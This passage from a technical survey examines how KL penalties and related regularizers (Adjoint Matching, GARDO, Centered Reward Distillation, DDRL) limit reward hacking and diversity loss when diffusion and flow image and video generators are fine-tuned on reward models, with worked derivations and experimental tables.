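The step-wise penalty also changes the optimum. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained with this penalty generally does not reach the tilted distribution, even with perfect optimization.

The one-number sampler shows why. Let the reward be x₀ itself and let β = 1. Tilting a standard Gaussian by exp(x₀) moves its mean from 0 to 1, so the target mean is 1. But training controls only the step from x₁ to x₀. For a given x₁, the reference step is a Gaussian with mean 0.8 · x₁ and variance 0.36, and tilting it raises the mean by 0.36. Averaged over all starting noises, the tuned model's mean is therefore 0.36 instead of 1. The remaining 0.64 would have come from drawing high values of x₁ more often, but the sampler always draws x₁ from the same Gaussian.

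For a full sampler, the optimum is

p*(x_T, x₀) = p_ref(x_T, x₀) · exp( [ r(x₀) − V(x_T) ] / β )

with V(x_T) = β ln E_ref[ exp(r(x₀)/β) | x_T ], a kind of average reward for the images that the reference model makes from x_T. The unwanted V(x_T) lowers the probability of good images that come from promising noise. Tuning can favour the better images within reach of each starting noise, but it cannot favour the better starting noises.

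The bias is worst for a deterministic sampler, where each starting noise leads to only one image, so the optimum is the reference model itself. The flow-matching penalty is consistent with this, since its 1/σₜ term becomes infinite as the sampling noise disappears. An unweighted velocity anchor stays finite and allows training, but it is not a KL divergence between paths. Language models do not have this problem because they have no starting noise.

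An earlier remedy was to train a second model that supplies better starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make the starting noise irrelevant. If x₀ is independent of x_T, then V(x_T) is the same for every x_T and disappears into the normalizing constant. In the one-number sampler, this means x₀ = z, and the mean then moves by the full 1. In rectified flow, it means adding noise during training according to

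σₜ² = 2t / (1 − t)

This memoryless noise schedule is infinite at t = 1, where the latent is pure noise, and falls to zero as the image nears completion. The heavy early noise removes the influence of the starting point x_T. Other schedules also do this, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets users switch to any other sampler after fine-tuning, including a deterministic one, and still get the tilted distribution. In their one-dimensional test, fine-tuning with constant noise gave a visibly wrong distribution, while the memoryless schedule gave the right one.

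The memoryless schedule also makes the path bound exact at the optimum. There, the tuned model reweights each path only by its final image, so the distribution of paths leading to any given image is unchanged and the path divergence equals the image divergence. Ho and colleagues' original sampler is already memoryless in the limit of many small steps, so the bias matters most for flow matching and for the deterministic samplers that people now prefer.

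Adjoint Matching, the training method in the same paper, generates an image with memoryless noise, computes the gradient of the reward at that image, and carries the gradient back along the path through the frozen reference model. The tuned network then learns, by ordinary regression, to differ from the reference velocity by an amount determined by this gradient. The regression target already includes the KL penalty, so the method needs no separate penalty term. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) extends the regression to other noise schedules, but with these the final image still depends partly on the starting noise, so the guarantee no longer holds.

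### Reverse and forward KL

The divergence used so far, KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref), is called the reverse KL. The forward KL, KL(p_ref ‖ p_θ), swaps the two models and averages over the reference model's images. In the example with three kinds of image, a generator that makes only excellent ones has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.099), about 2.3. Its forward KL is infinite, because it never makes the ordinary images that make up 90% of the reference distribution.

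For a single denoising step, the forward and reverse KL are equal, since the squared difference of means is the same in both directions. Over a whole path, they differ only in which model's noisy images are used to compare the networks. The reverse KL uses images from the tuned model's paths, and the forward KL uses images from the reference model's. Fan and colleagues use a forward version when they fine-tune on a fixed set of the pretrained model's images. Training on real photographs alongside the reward works in a similar way.

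People often describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, meaning that it can stay low even when the model loses whole kinds of image, and forward KL as mass-covering. *TMPO* (2026) uses the mass-covering property to derive a guarantee. If the forward KL from a target distribution to the tuned model is below δ, no path's probability can differ from its target by more than √(δ/2). At δ = 0.02 this limit is 0.1, so a path with a target probability below 10% could still disappear entirely.

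GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these labels mislead when the divergence is a penalty added to a reward. The labels come from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single Gaussian, to a target with several peaks. There the fit must either pick one peak or spread over all of them. A flexible model can match the target whichever divergence it minimizes, so what matters is the target. The derivation above already showed that training with a reverse-KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL to p*. A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum:

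p(x₀) = β · p_ref(x₀) / ( Λ − r(x₀) )

where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the three kinds of image, with β set so that both penalties reach the same average proxy reward, the formulas give very different mixtures.

| Penalty | β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploits | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.05 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 0.87 |
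| Forward KL | 0.134 | 24% | 7% | 69% | 0.87 |

The forward penalty keeps more of the ordinary images, as expected, but it also allows twice as many exploits. It strongly penalizes dropping common reference images but barely penalizes making a rare image common, so it is the wrong protection when the reward model has exploitable errors.

A forward-KL penalty may be the right choice when the reward is reliable. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports language-model experiments on problems with checkable answers, in which a reverse-KL penalty left one style of solution while a forward-KL penalty preserved several. It explains the result by comparing the forward penalty to continual rehearsal of what the model already knew. This is compatible with the result from GX-Chen and colleagues, because they describe where training would end if it ran to the optimum, and real runs stop earlier.

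### Does a KL penalty preserve diversity?

In theory, a reverse-KL penalty prevents complete collapse, but the guarantee is weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with any positive β, every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That probability can be very small. In the worked example at β = 0.02, ordinary images keep a probability of about one in 80 million.

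GX-Chen and colleagues make this precise by comparing any two outputs at the optimum:

ln( p*(1) / p*(2) ) = ln( p_ref(1) / p_ref(2) ) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

They identify two situations in which the result is not diverse. In the first, β is small and rewards vary, so tiny differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, which they describe as common, an output that scores 0.1 higher than an equally likely one becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable. In the second, two outputs have equal rewards, so the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. A correct answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to others with the same reward.

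Their title overstates the result. They acknowledge that both kinds of penalty can have optima with several peaks if β suits the rewards and the reference probabilities. They also call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, a standard that many pretrained generators would fail before any reward training. The equal-reward case fails that standard but loses no diversity relative to the reference model. With a GenEval reward of 1 for every correct image, the optimum keeps the reference model's variety among correct images. The equal-reward case therefore cannot explain the sharp drop in diversity that Passaro and colleagues measured on GenEval, unless the lost variety was mostly among incorrect images.

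GX-Chen and colleagues experimented with language models and models that design molecules, not image generators. In the simplest experiment, they trained a language model to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended with a single answer, usually 1, which the original model had favoured.

Their remedy is to raise the reward of good but rare outputs until all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. For every output above a chosen reward threshold, the new reward is

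r(z) + β · ( ln p_ref(z) − ln p_ref(x₀) )

where z is a good output that the reference model makes often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the output's current probability, on the ground that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and does not remove it. Both remedies need the probability of a finished output, which a language model provides and a diffusion model does not. The bonus for rarity would also go to exploits, since they score above any threshold that good images pass.

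## What a fixed KL penalty costs and what it prevents

### Early tests

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit", once with a KL penalty and once without. The penalized model did well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which they had not trained on. Without the penalty, some rabbits had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes.

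The penalty helped less in a supervised version of the experiment, which trained on a fixed set of the pretrained model's images, each weighted by its reward. There it improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered ImageReward. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to this forward version of the penalty, which never covers the new images that the tuned model generates.

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds the KL penalty into the training target. The formula for the tilted distribution implies that, for two images of the same prompt, the log ratios of tuned to reference probability must differ by the difference in reward divided by β. PRDP generates images for a prompt, compares them in pairs and uses regression to make their denoising paths satisfy this equation.

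The PRDP paper tested this by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score for 250 epochs, with 45 animal names as prompts, and comparing PRDP at β = 10 with DDPO, which has no KL penalty. DDPO ended up making similar pictures for every animal. This doesn't lower the reward, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt as input. A KL penalty penalizes it heavily, since the reference model rarely makes the same picture for "cat" and "horse". PRDP's animals still matched their prompts.

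This is weaker evidence than the rabbit test, because PRDP and DDPO differ in more than the penalty, including in how stable their training is. When Deng and colleagues used each method to maximize the HPSv2 score on more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised the score from 0.269 to 0.318, while DDPO lowered it to 0.246. Reward hacking cannot explain DDPO's drop, because it would have raised the score.

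### Nearly equal rewards with and without a penalty

Liu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards, each with and without a KL penalty. They then measured image quality on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts unrelated to the training tasks. DeQA in the table below is a multimodal language model that rates low-level flaws such as distortions and damaged textures.

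| Training reward | β | Reward reached | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| OCR | 0 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| OCR | 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 6.15 | 1.24 |
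| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.28 |

On GenEval and OCR, the penalty lowered the reward by at most 0.01 and prevented most of the damage. The GenEval model's DeQA score fell by 1.30 points without the penalty and by 0.06 with it. The penalized models also scored higher than the pretrained model on ImageReward, but slightly lower on aesthetics.

Training on PickScore without a penalty caused a different problem. The model settled on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Image quality did not fall, probably because PickScore resembles the scores used to check it. With the penalty, the pictures stayed varied. Liu and colleagues support this with example images rather than a diversity measure, so the size of the effect is unclear.

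The main drawback of the KL penalty was that runs improved more slowly at first and took longer to reach a similar reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because the penalized GenEval model produced much better images at the same final reward. Comparing the first checkpoints to reach 0.95 would be slightly stricter, because a model can keep drifting after its reward levels off.

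The result also depended on β, which Liu and colleagues tuned until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training. Even then, they saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Equal numbers of training steps

He and colleagues used the same base model and the same two rule-based rewards, but stopped the runs for each reward after a fixed number of steps. They also tested whether GRPO should divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

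| Training reward and steps | Divides by standard deviation | β | Reward reached | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | Yes | 0 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | No | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | No | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| OCR, 600 | Yes | 0 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
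| OCR, 600 | No | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR, 600 | No | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |

With a penalty of β = 0.01, HPSv3 ended slightly above the pretrained model's level and diversity slightly below it. Scores were lower than without the penalty, by 13 points on GenEval and 6 points on OCR. He et al. describe the loss as more than 10 points, which is true only of GenEval. The penalized run achieved 58% of the unpenalized run's gain over the pretrained model on GenEval and 82% on OCR.

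The penalty also protected an ability that the reward did not measure. Training on OCR without a penalty made the model worse at drawing the right objects, lowering its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.57, or to 0.52 with standard-deviation normalization. With the penalty, the score was 0.64.

These results look much less favourable than those of Liu and colleagues, whose penalized model reached 0.95 on GenEval. Longer training is one likely reason. Another may be that Liu and colleagues kept the normalization. As explained earlier, normalization makes their β of 0.04 act roughly like 0.04 · s on the raw reward, where s is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. That is 0.01 when s is 0.25 but only 0.002 when s is 0.05. Their penalty therefore weakens as the images in a group get more similar scores, while the penalty in He and colleagues' runs keeps its full weight.

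### Why a small standard deviation amplifies noise

Suppose GRPO generates 24 images of a sign with a ten-letter word, and every image is correct. The text reader gives 23 of them a score of 1 but misreads one letter in the last, which gets 0.9. The group's mean is 0.996 and its standard deviation is 0.020, so the last image receives an advantage of −4.8. It would have received the same advantage if it had contained no legible text and scored 0. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −0.10 for the misread letter and −0.96 for the missing text, so the misreading would be penalised only about a tenth as much.

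Learned rewards have the same problem in a less visible form. If the true quality of a group's images has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, errors make up about 1% of the variance in the scores. If training makes the images so alike that the standard deviation of their true quality falls to 0.02, errors make up half of the variance. The division scales the scores in both groups to the same spread, so the update is just as large in the second case.

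He and colleagues therefore recommend subtracting the mean and leaving out the division. Their results suggest the benefit is modest. On GenEval, the change recovered 0.18 of the 2.97 points of HPSv3 that the unpenalized run had lost. On OCR, it recovered 0.21 of 1.59 points, along with about a third of the lost diversity. Amplified noise is therefore a small part of the damage in these runs. It could matter more with a learned reward, where nearly identical images rarely get exactly the same score, but these experiments used only rule-based rewards.

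### Counting beyond the training range

A fixed penalty may also stop a model from learning tasks the reference model can hardly do. To test this, He and colleagues trained on prompts asking for one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven. The table gives the share of images with the right number of objects after 2,000 steps.

| Model | Trained counts | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
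| Pretrained | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

At β = 0.04, the penalty clearly held the model back. At β = 0.01, accuracy on the trained counts was 21 points lower than with no penalty, but accuracy on the new counts was almost the same. He et al. argue that a KL penalty prevents a model from discovering behaviour that the reference model lacks. The table supports this at β = 0.04, but hardly at β = 0.01.

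The tilted distribution from the previous section shows why a factor of four in β can matter so much. Suppose the reference model draws nine objects correctly once in a hundred attempts and otherwise misses by one. Under the counting reward given earlier, a near miss earns 8/9, so the reward for a correct image is only 0.11 higher. The optimum raises the success rate from 1% to about 14% at β = 0.04, and to above 99% at β = 0.01. The real penalty applies to denoising paths and is stricter, but the calculation suggests that the larger coefficient may limit what the model can learn however long it trains, while the smaller one mainly slows learning.

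Liu and colleagues also found that a penalized model can learn to count more objects than its training examples contained. With a β of 0.04 for GenEval, they trained on two, three or four objects and tested on five or six, where accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The method also generalized to new kinds of object. After training on 60 object classes, the GenEval score on 20 others rose from 0.64 to 0.90.

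### Raising β at matched reward

Neither study establishes how much benefit each increase in β brings. Passaro and colleagues measured this in the matched-reward comparison described earlier by training RAM with several coefficients. The pretrained model has a diversity of 0.258 on the OCR prompts and 0.302 on the GenEval prompts.

| Reward reached | β | Average steps | Fréchet distance | DreamSim diversity |
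|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR 0.96 | 2 | 67 | 219 | 0.128 |
| OCR 0.96 | 4 | 123 | 138 | 0.185 |
| OCR 0.96 | 5 | 137 | 137 | 0.192 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 157 | 133 | 0.163 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 2 | 143 | 117 | 0.170 |
| GenEval 0.95 | 3 | 187 | 113 | 0.184 |

On OCR, raising β from 2 to 5 doubled the training time, but almost all of the reduction in drift came by β = 4. Going from β = 4 to β = 5 took about 10% more time and raised diversity slightly, but any change in the Fréchet distance was within the variation between seeds. ImageReward fell from 1.00 for the pretrained model to 0.55 under the weakest penalty, β = 2, but was 1.06 at β = 4.

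The penalty preserved diversity less well than it limited drift. At β = 2, the OCR model had lost half of the pretrained model's diversity, and at β = 5 it had still lost a quarter. On GenEval, diversity hardly depended on β. Raising β from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184, which recovered about 15% of the diversity that training had removed.

The models also lost some diversity on other prompts. On DrawBench, the pretrained model has a diversity of 0.274. The OCR models stayed fairly close, at 0.245 to 0.252, but the GenEval models fell to between 0.193 and 0.214, so learning to arrange objects had made their other pictures more alike.

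A larger β did not always slow training. On GenEval, runs with β = 2 reached the target in slightly fewer steps on average than runs with β = 1, and with less drift. This is probably because a stronger penalty can, up to a point, stabilize training. At β = 1, the three seeds took 100, 160 and 210 steps, and their Fréchet distances varied far more than at β = 2 or 3. In a single OCR run at β = 1, the reward collapsed after its peak.

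Past that point, the reward was lower. On GenEval at β = 4, not every seed reached 0.95, and all three peaked between steps 170 and 240 and then declined. On OCR, larger coefficients made the reward plateau instead, with peaks of 0.950 at β = 8 and 0.923 at β = 12. Those two figures come from one seed each. A missed target alone also does not prove that β is too large, because not every OCR seed reached 0.96 at β = 3, but all of them did at β = 4 and β = 5.

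The usable range is therefore narrow, and it differs between tasks. On GenEval, coefficients up to 3 worked for a target of 0.95, but only β = 2 reached 0.96 on every seed. Finding such a value can take more compute than the penalty itself adds. Passaro and colleagues allowed each GenEval run up to 288 GPU hours, so trying four coefficients with three seeds each could take up to 3,456 GPU hours.

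### The reference model's own faults

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with another algorithm on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A smaller coefficient made training faster, while a larger one usually gave better-looking images, judged by comparing examples.

Zhu and colleagues also ran into a problem with the reference model. To save computation, their method generates training images without classifier-free guidance. The pretrained model can make much worse images without guidance, so a strong penalty for departing from its unguided predictions pulls the tuned model towards poor images. They therefore use the guided predictions as the reference. If the reward contributed nothing, training would teach the model to imitate its guided output without the second prediction that guidance normally needs.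 Because guidance makes images less varied, such a penalty protects only the diversity that remains under guidance.

Faults of content can persist in the same way, since a KL penalty discourages changes to biases and useful behaviour alike. Fan and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, when prompted for "Four roses", tended to make pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Fine-tuning with DPOK, which includes a KL penalty, replaced these with flowers and raised ImageReward from −0.52 to 1.12. The penalty did not prevent this change because it was very small compared with the difference in reward. A bias that barely affects the reward would be more likely to survive.

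### Lost reward or lost time

A KL penalty appears to lower reward in the runs of He and colleagues, and to slow training in those of Passaro and colleagues. These can both be true of the same training run, because a model that improves more slowly has a lower reward when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Reward at a fixed step count is the useful measure for someone who can run only 2,000 steps, but it does not show what the penalized model could have reached with more.

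The 13-point shortfall on GenEval was probably mostly due to the penalty slowing training. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with the same base model, the same reward and a penalized version of the same algorithm, though their penalty may have been weaker because of the difference in normalization. However, the average reward under the tilted distribution falls as β rises, so above some β even perfect training would end below the target. The OCR plateaus at β = 8 and β = 12 fit this explanation.

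Comparing models at matched reward also changes the conclusion about diversity. The penalized GenEval model of He and colleagues was about as varied as the pretrained one, but its reward was only 0.81. Passaro and colleagues measured the GenEval checkpoint released by Liu and colleagues, which had a reward of 0.95, and found a diversity of 0.155, about half the pretrained model's 0.302. This checkpoint appears to be the penalized model, since its ImageReward on DrawBench was 1.01, close to the 1.03 that Liu and colleagues report with the penalty and far from the 0.44 without it. The penalty therefore seems to have kept the images clean at that reward without preserving their diversity.

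## Penalties that vary by sample, follow the model or act on finished images

A fixed KL penalty applies one coefficient to every image and always pulls the tuned model towards the same pretrained model. It compares the two models only on noisy images from the tuned model's sampling runs. It also penalizes changes to the denoising path even when the finished images stay the same. Researchers have tried to fix each of these faults.

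### Penalizing only suspicious images

He and colleagues argue that a penalty is useful only for images whose proxy reward is misleadingly high. If the proxy ranks two images correctly, shifting probability towards the better one does no harm, and a penalty only slows the shift. Their method, GARDO (Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization), therefore leaves most images unpenalized.

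Nobody can observe which rewards are misleading, so GARDO uses disagreement between reward models as a sign of it:

1. Compute each image's win rate under the proxy reward, meaning the share of the batch that it outscores.
2. Compute the same win rate under two auxiliary rewards, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward, and average the two.
3. Subtract the auxiliary average from the proxy win rate. The result is the image's uncertainty U.
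4. Apply the KL penalty to the 10% of images with the highest U, and to no others.

Suppose a batch holds ten pictures of a sign, and the one with the most legible text has a background of grey static. It outscores nine pictures on OCR, none on aesthetics and one on ImageReward. Its auxiliary win rates of 0 and 0.1 average 0.05, so U = 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and training penalizes it. Another picture has win rates of 0.8 on OCR and 0.7 and 0.9 on the auxiliary rewards, so U = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 and it receives no penalty.

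The auxiliary rewards affect only which images are penalized. He et al. also tried adding them to the training reward, with a weight of 0.1 each and no KL penalty, but the OCR reward then rose much more slowly.

Win rates make scores on different scales comparable, but they only compare each image with others in the batch. The gate picks out about a tenth of the images even if all are fine. If all the images deteriorate together, their ranks may not change. The gate also misses any flaw that the auxiliary models reward as much as the proxy does.

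GARDO adjusts the 10% share during training. The share grows by a tenth when a batch's average U exceeds every average from the previous 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below all of them. If no images tie, every reward produces the same average win rate, so the average U is exactly zero however suspicious the batch is. Ties on the proxy push the average U below zero. The rule therefore tends to relax the penalty as training succeeds with OCR or GenEval, where many images eventually score exactly 1. In the published runs, the share stayed near 10%.

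### Resetting the reference model

The second part of GARDO replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, and otherwise after 100 gradient steps. He et al. found that with the gate alone, progress still slowed late in training because the tuned model had moved far from the pretrained one. Resetting the reference removes the accumulated penalty. It also helps with good images that the pretrained model almost never makes, since the new reference makes them more often.

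The same is true of exploits. Zhu and colleagues work out what happens if training reaches its optimum before each reset. The first stage ends at the tilted distribution, and the second stage tilts that distribution again:

p₁ ∝ p₀ · exp(r/β)

p₂ ∝ p₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ p₀ · exp(2r/β)

After K stages the exponent is K · r/β, so K stages with coefficient β give the same result as a single stage with β/K. In the earlier example with ordinary images, excellent images and exploits, a coefficient of 0.1 limited exploits to 5%. A second stage would raise them to 35%, as with β = 0.05, and a fifth stage would raise them to 99.6%, as with β = 0.02.

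GARDO resets the reference at least 19 times before the end of a 2,000-step run. Each stage is too short to reach its optimum, so the tilt builds up more slowly than in this calculation. Still, a moving reference limits only the model's drift between resets, not its total drift.

Between steps 600 and 1,400 of GARDO's OCR run, the OCR reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.60. This drift is small, and some of it may be a trade-off for the higher reward.

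### GARDO's diversity weighting and results

The third part of GARDO works against diversity loss. For each image in a group, it computes the cosine distance dᵢ to the most similar other image, using features from the vision network DINOv3. It then multiplies the advantage by this distance, but only if the advantage is positive:

Aᵢ → Aᵢ · dᵢ if Aᵢ > 0

A good image that nearly duplicates another gets almost no reinforcement. Being unusual doesn't help a bad image, though it could if the method added a diversity bonus to the reward.

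He and colleagues describe this as amplifying diverse images. But as written, the factor mostly shrinks advantages, because images of the same prompt usually have cosine distances well below 1. GARDO also starts all the images in a group from the same noise, so dᵢ measures only the variety created by the sampler's added noise, whereas users mostly get variety from different starting noises.

The table compares GARDO with the unpenalized and fixed-penalty runs from the previous section. All the models are versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

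| Training reward and steps | Method | Reward reached | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | – | GenEval 0.63, OCR 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, 2,000 | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
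| OCR, 600 | No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| OCR, 600 | Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR, 600 | GARDO without diversity weighting | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| OCR, 600 | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO learned about as fast as the unpenalized runs and avoided most of the damage. On GenEval, it avoided 86% of the HPSv3 drop seen in unpenalized training, though its score still ended below the pretrained model's. On OCR, its HPSv3 score ended level with the pretrained model's.

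Some of the other evidence is less independent than it looks. He and colleagues list the aesthetic score and ImageReward among their held-out rewards, but both control the gate. They also measure diversity with DINOv3, which also supplies the diversity weights, so the figure of 24.95 may overstate the variety that people would notice. HPSv3 and PickScore are not used in training. On the GenEval run, PickScore was 22.34 with GARDO, 21.92 without a penalty and 22.40 for the pretrained model.

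The ablation removes only the diversity weighting, which accounts for about a quarter of the HPSv3 gain on GenEval. The gate and the resets together account for the rest, but no run uses one without the other, so either could matter more. Using only the resets would still penalize every image, while using only the gate would keep the pretrained model as the reference.

In the counting test, GARDO matched the unpenalized run on one to nine objects, with an accuracy of 0.77, and beat it on ten, with 0.38 against 0.28. On eleven the two were close, at 0.18 and 0.15. The gain cannot come from a lighter penalty, since the other run had no penalty. It may come from the diversity weighting, which makes training reinforce a wider range of correct images.

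GARDO did not preserve diversity with every training algorithm. In one experiment, He and colleagues combined it with DiffusionNFT, a faster method that trains on finished images with fresh noise added. After 400 steps, GenEval was at 0.95 and HPSv3 had risen to 12.17, but diversity was 14.57, a third below the pretrained model's. Without a penalty, diversity was 11.78.

### A guided reference and a reward-dependent penalty

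Zhu and colleagues keep a moving reference but add a fixed one to stop the tilt from building up. Their method, Centered Reward Distillation, applies the idea behind PRDP to groups of 24 images instead of pairs. At the optimum, an image's reward rᵢ equals β times its log ratio ℓᵢ = ln( p_θ(xᵢ) / p_ref(xᵢ) ), plus a constant that is the same for all images of one prompt. Subtracting the group average from each side removes the constant:

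rᵢ − r̄ = β · (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

Training minimizes the squared difference between the two sides, and can give high-reward images more weight in the average.

Zhu and colleagues approximate the log ratio by adding noise to the finished image and comparing how well the two networks predict the true velocity v:

ℓᵢ ≈ average of ( ‖v_ref − v‖² − ‖v_θ − v‖² )

If the tuned network has the smaller error, the image has probably become more likely.

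The reference in this equation is a slowly updated average of recent versions of the tuned model. With a faster update, the OCR reward rose sooner, but the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds.

The second, fixed reference is the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, for the reason given in the previous section. The strength of this penalty depends on the image:

β(x) = r(x) · β_init, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1

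An image with an OCR reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the penalty of an image with perfect text. Bad images need to change, so they are penalized less. A high-scoring image has little room for real improvement, and changing it further is more likely to exploit the reward model.

Unlike GARDO's gate, this rule gives the full penalty to any image with perfect text, whether the text is on a realistic shopfront or on grey static. Once most images score near 1, the penalty is almost the same as a fixed one, so its main benefit should be faster learning early on. In the ablation, the reward did rise faster, with little visible loss of quality.

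On GenEval, Centered Reward Distillation scored 0.93, with an aesthetic score of 5.44 and an ImageReward of 0.98. *Flow-GRPO* with its fixed penalty scored 0.95, with an aesthetic score of 5.25 and an ImageReward of 1.03. On OCR both scored 0.92, and *Flow-GRPO* had the slightly higher ImageReward, 0.95 against 0.87. Centered Reward Distillation therefore produces images about as good as those from a well-chosen fixed penalty, but its training converges much faster than *Flow-GRPO*'s. Each run took less than 36 hours on at most four H100 GPUs. DiffusionNFT scored 0.97 on OCR, but its ImageReward fell to −0.81. The comparison includes no diversity measure.

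### Measuring the penalty on data

Both methods so far evaluate the penalty on images that the tuned model generates. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, see this as the main cause of reward hacking. As training changes the model, it generates noisy intermediate images unlike any that the reference network saw in pretraining. The reference network's predictions on these images may be poor, in which case a penalty for departing from them gives little protection.

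Their evidence comes from training Cosmos2.5, a video generator, with a large coefficient, β = 0.1. The KL divergence stopped rising midway through training, but later videos still had noisy textures.

A simpler explanation for this result is that the KL divergence between paths can be stable without being small. The divergence measures the distance from what the reference model generates, whether or not that model's predictions are good. If it is close to zero, noisy videos cannot be common unless the reference model also makes them. If it is larger but constant, the tuned model can still replace harmless changes with harmful ones.

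Ye and colleagues' method, DDRL (data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning), leaves the reference model out of training. For each prompt it takes one example from a dataset and generates a group of new samples. At each denoising step it then minimizes

‖ε_θ(x̃ₜ, t) − ε‖² − A · ln p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

The first term is the ordinary pretraining loss on the data example with noise added, x̃ₜ. The second is the policy gradient for a generated sample, with its advantage A divided by β. Minimizing the pretraining loss is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL from the data to the model, so the first term keeps training the model to match good samples while the second raises the reward. The data can be real or generated in advance by the pretrained model.

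An ordinary forward-KL penalty has the wrong optimum, as the earlier section on KL showed. Ye and colleagues correct this in theory by replacing the reward r with −exp(−(r − Z)/β). The best distribution p must then satisfy

p_data(x) / p(x) = exp( −(r(x) − Z)/β )

so p(x) = p_data(x) · exp((r(x) − Z)/β), which is the tilted distribution again, with the data in place of the reference model. The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

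The algorithm used in DDRL's experiments omits the exponential to keep its rewards on the same scale as those of rival methods, so the theorem does not cover those experiments. Without the exponential, the objective is close to plain forward KL, which allowed more exploits than reverse KL at the same reward in the worked example. DDRL's results therefore need another explanation. Perhaps short runs stop long before reaching such an optimum, and constant training on good data keeps the model's output realistic in the meantime.

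In an unusually large human evaluation, fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had produced them. The evaluation compared DDRL with the untuned model, *Flow-GRPO* with a fixed penalty, and DanceGRPO, a similar method that Ye and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. Its eight settings covered two model sizes, two rewards, and prompts with or without a starting image.

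| Rival | DDRL's lead across the eight settings (share of votes won minus share lost) |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4 to 23 points |
| DanceGRPO | 3 to 11 points |
| *Flow-GRPO* | 4 to 13 points |

DDRL led in all 24 comparisons. Each had about 400 votes, perhaps half of them ties, so the standard error of a lead is around 3.5 points. Chance could explain the smallest leads, but not a lead in every comparison.

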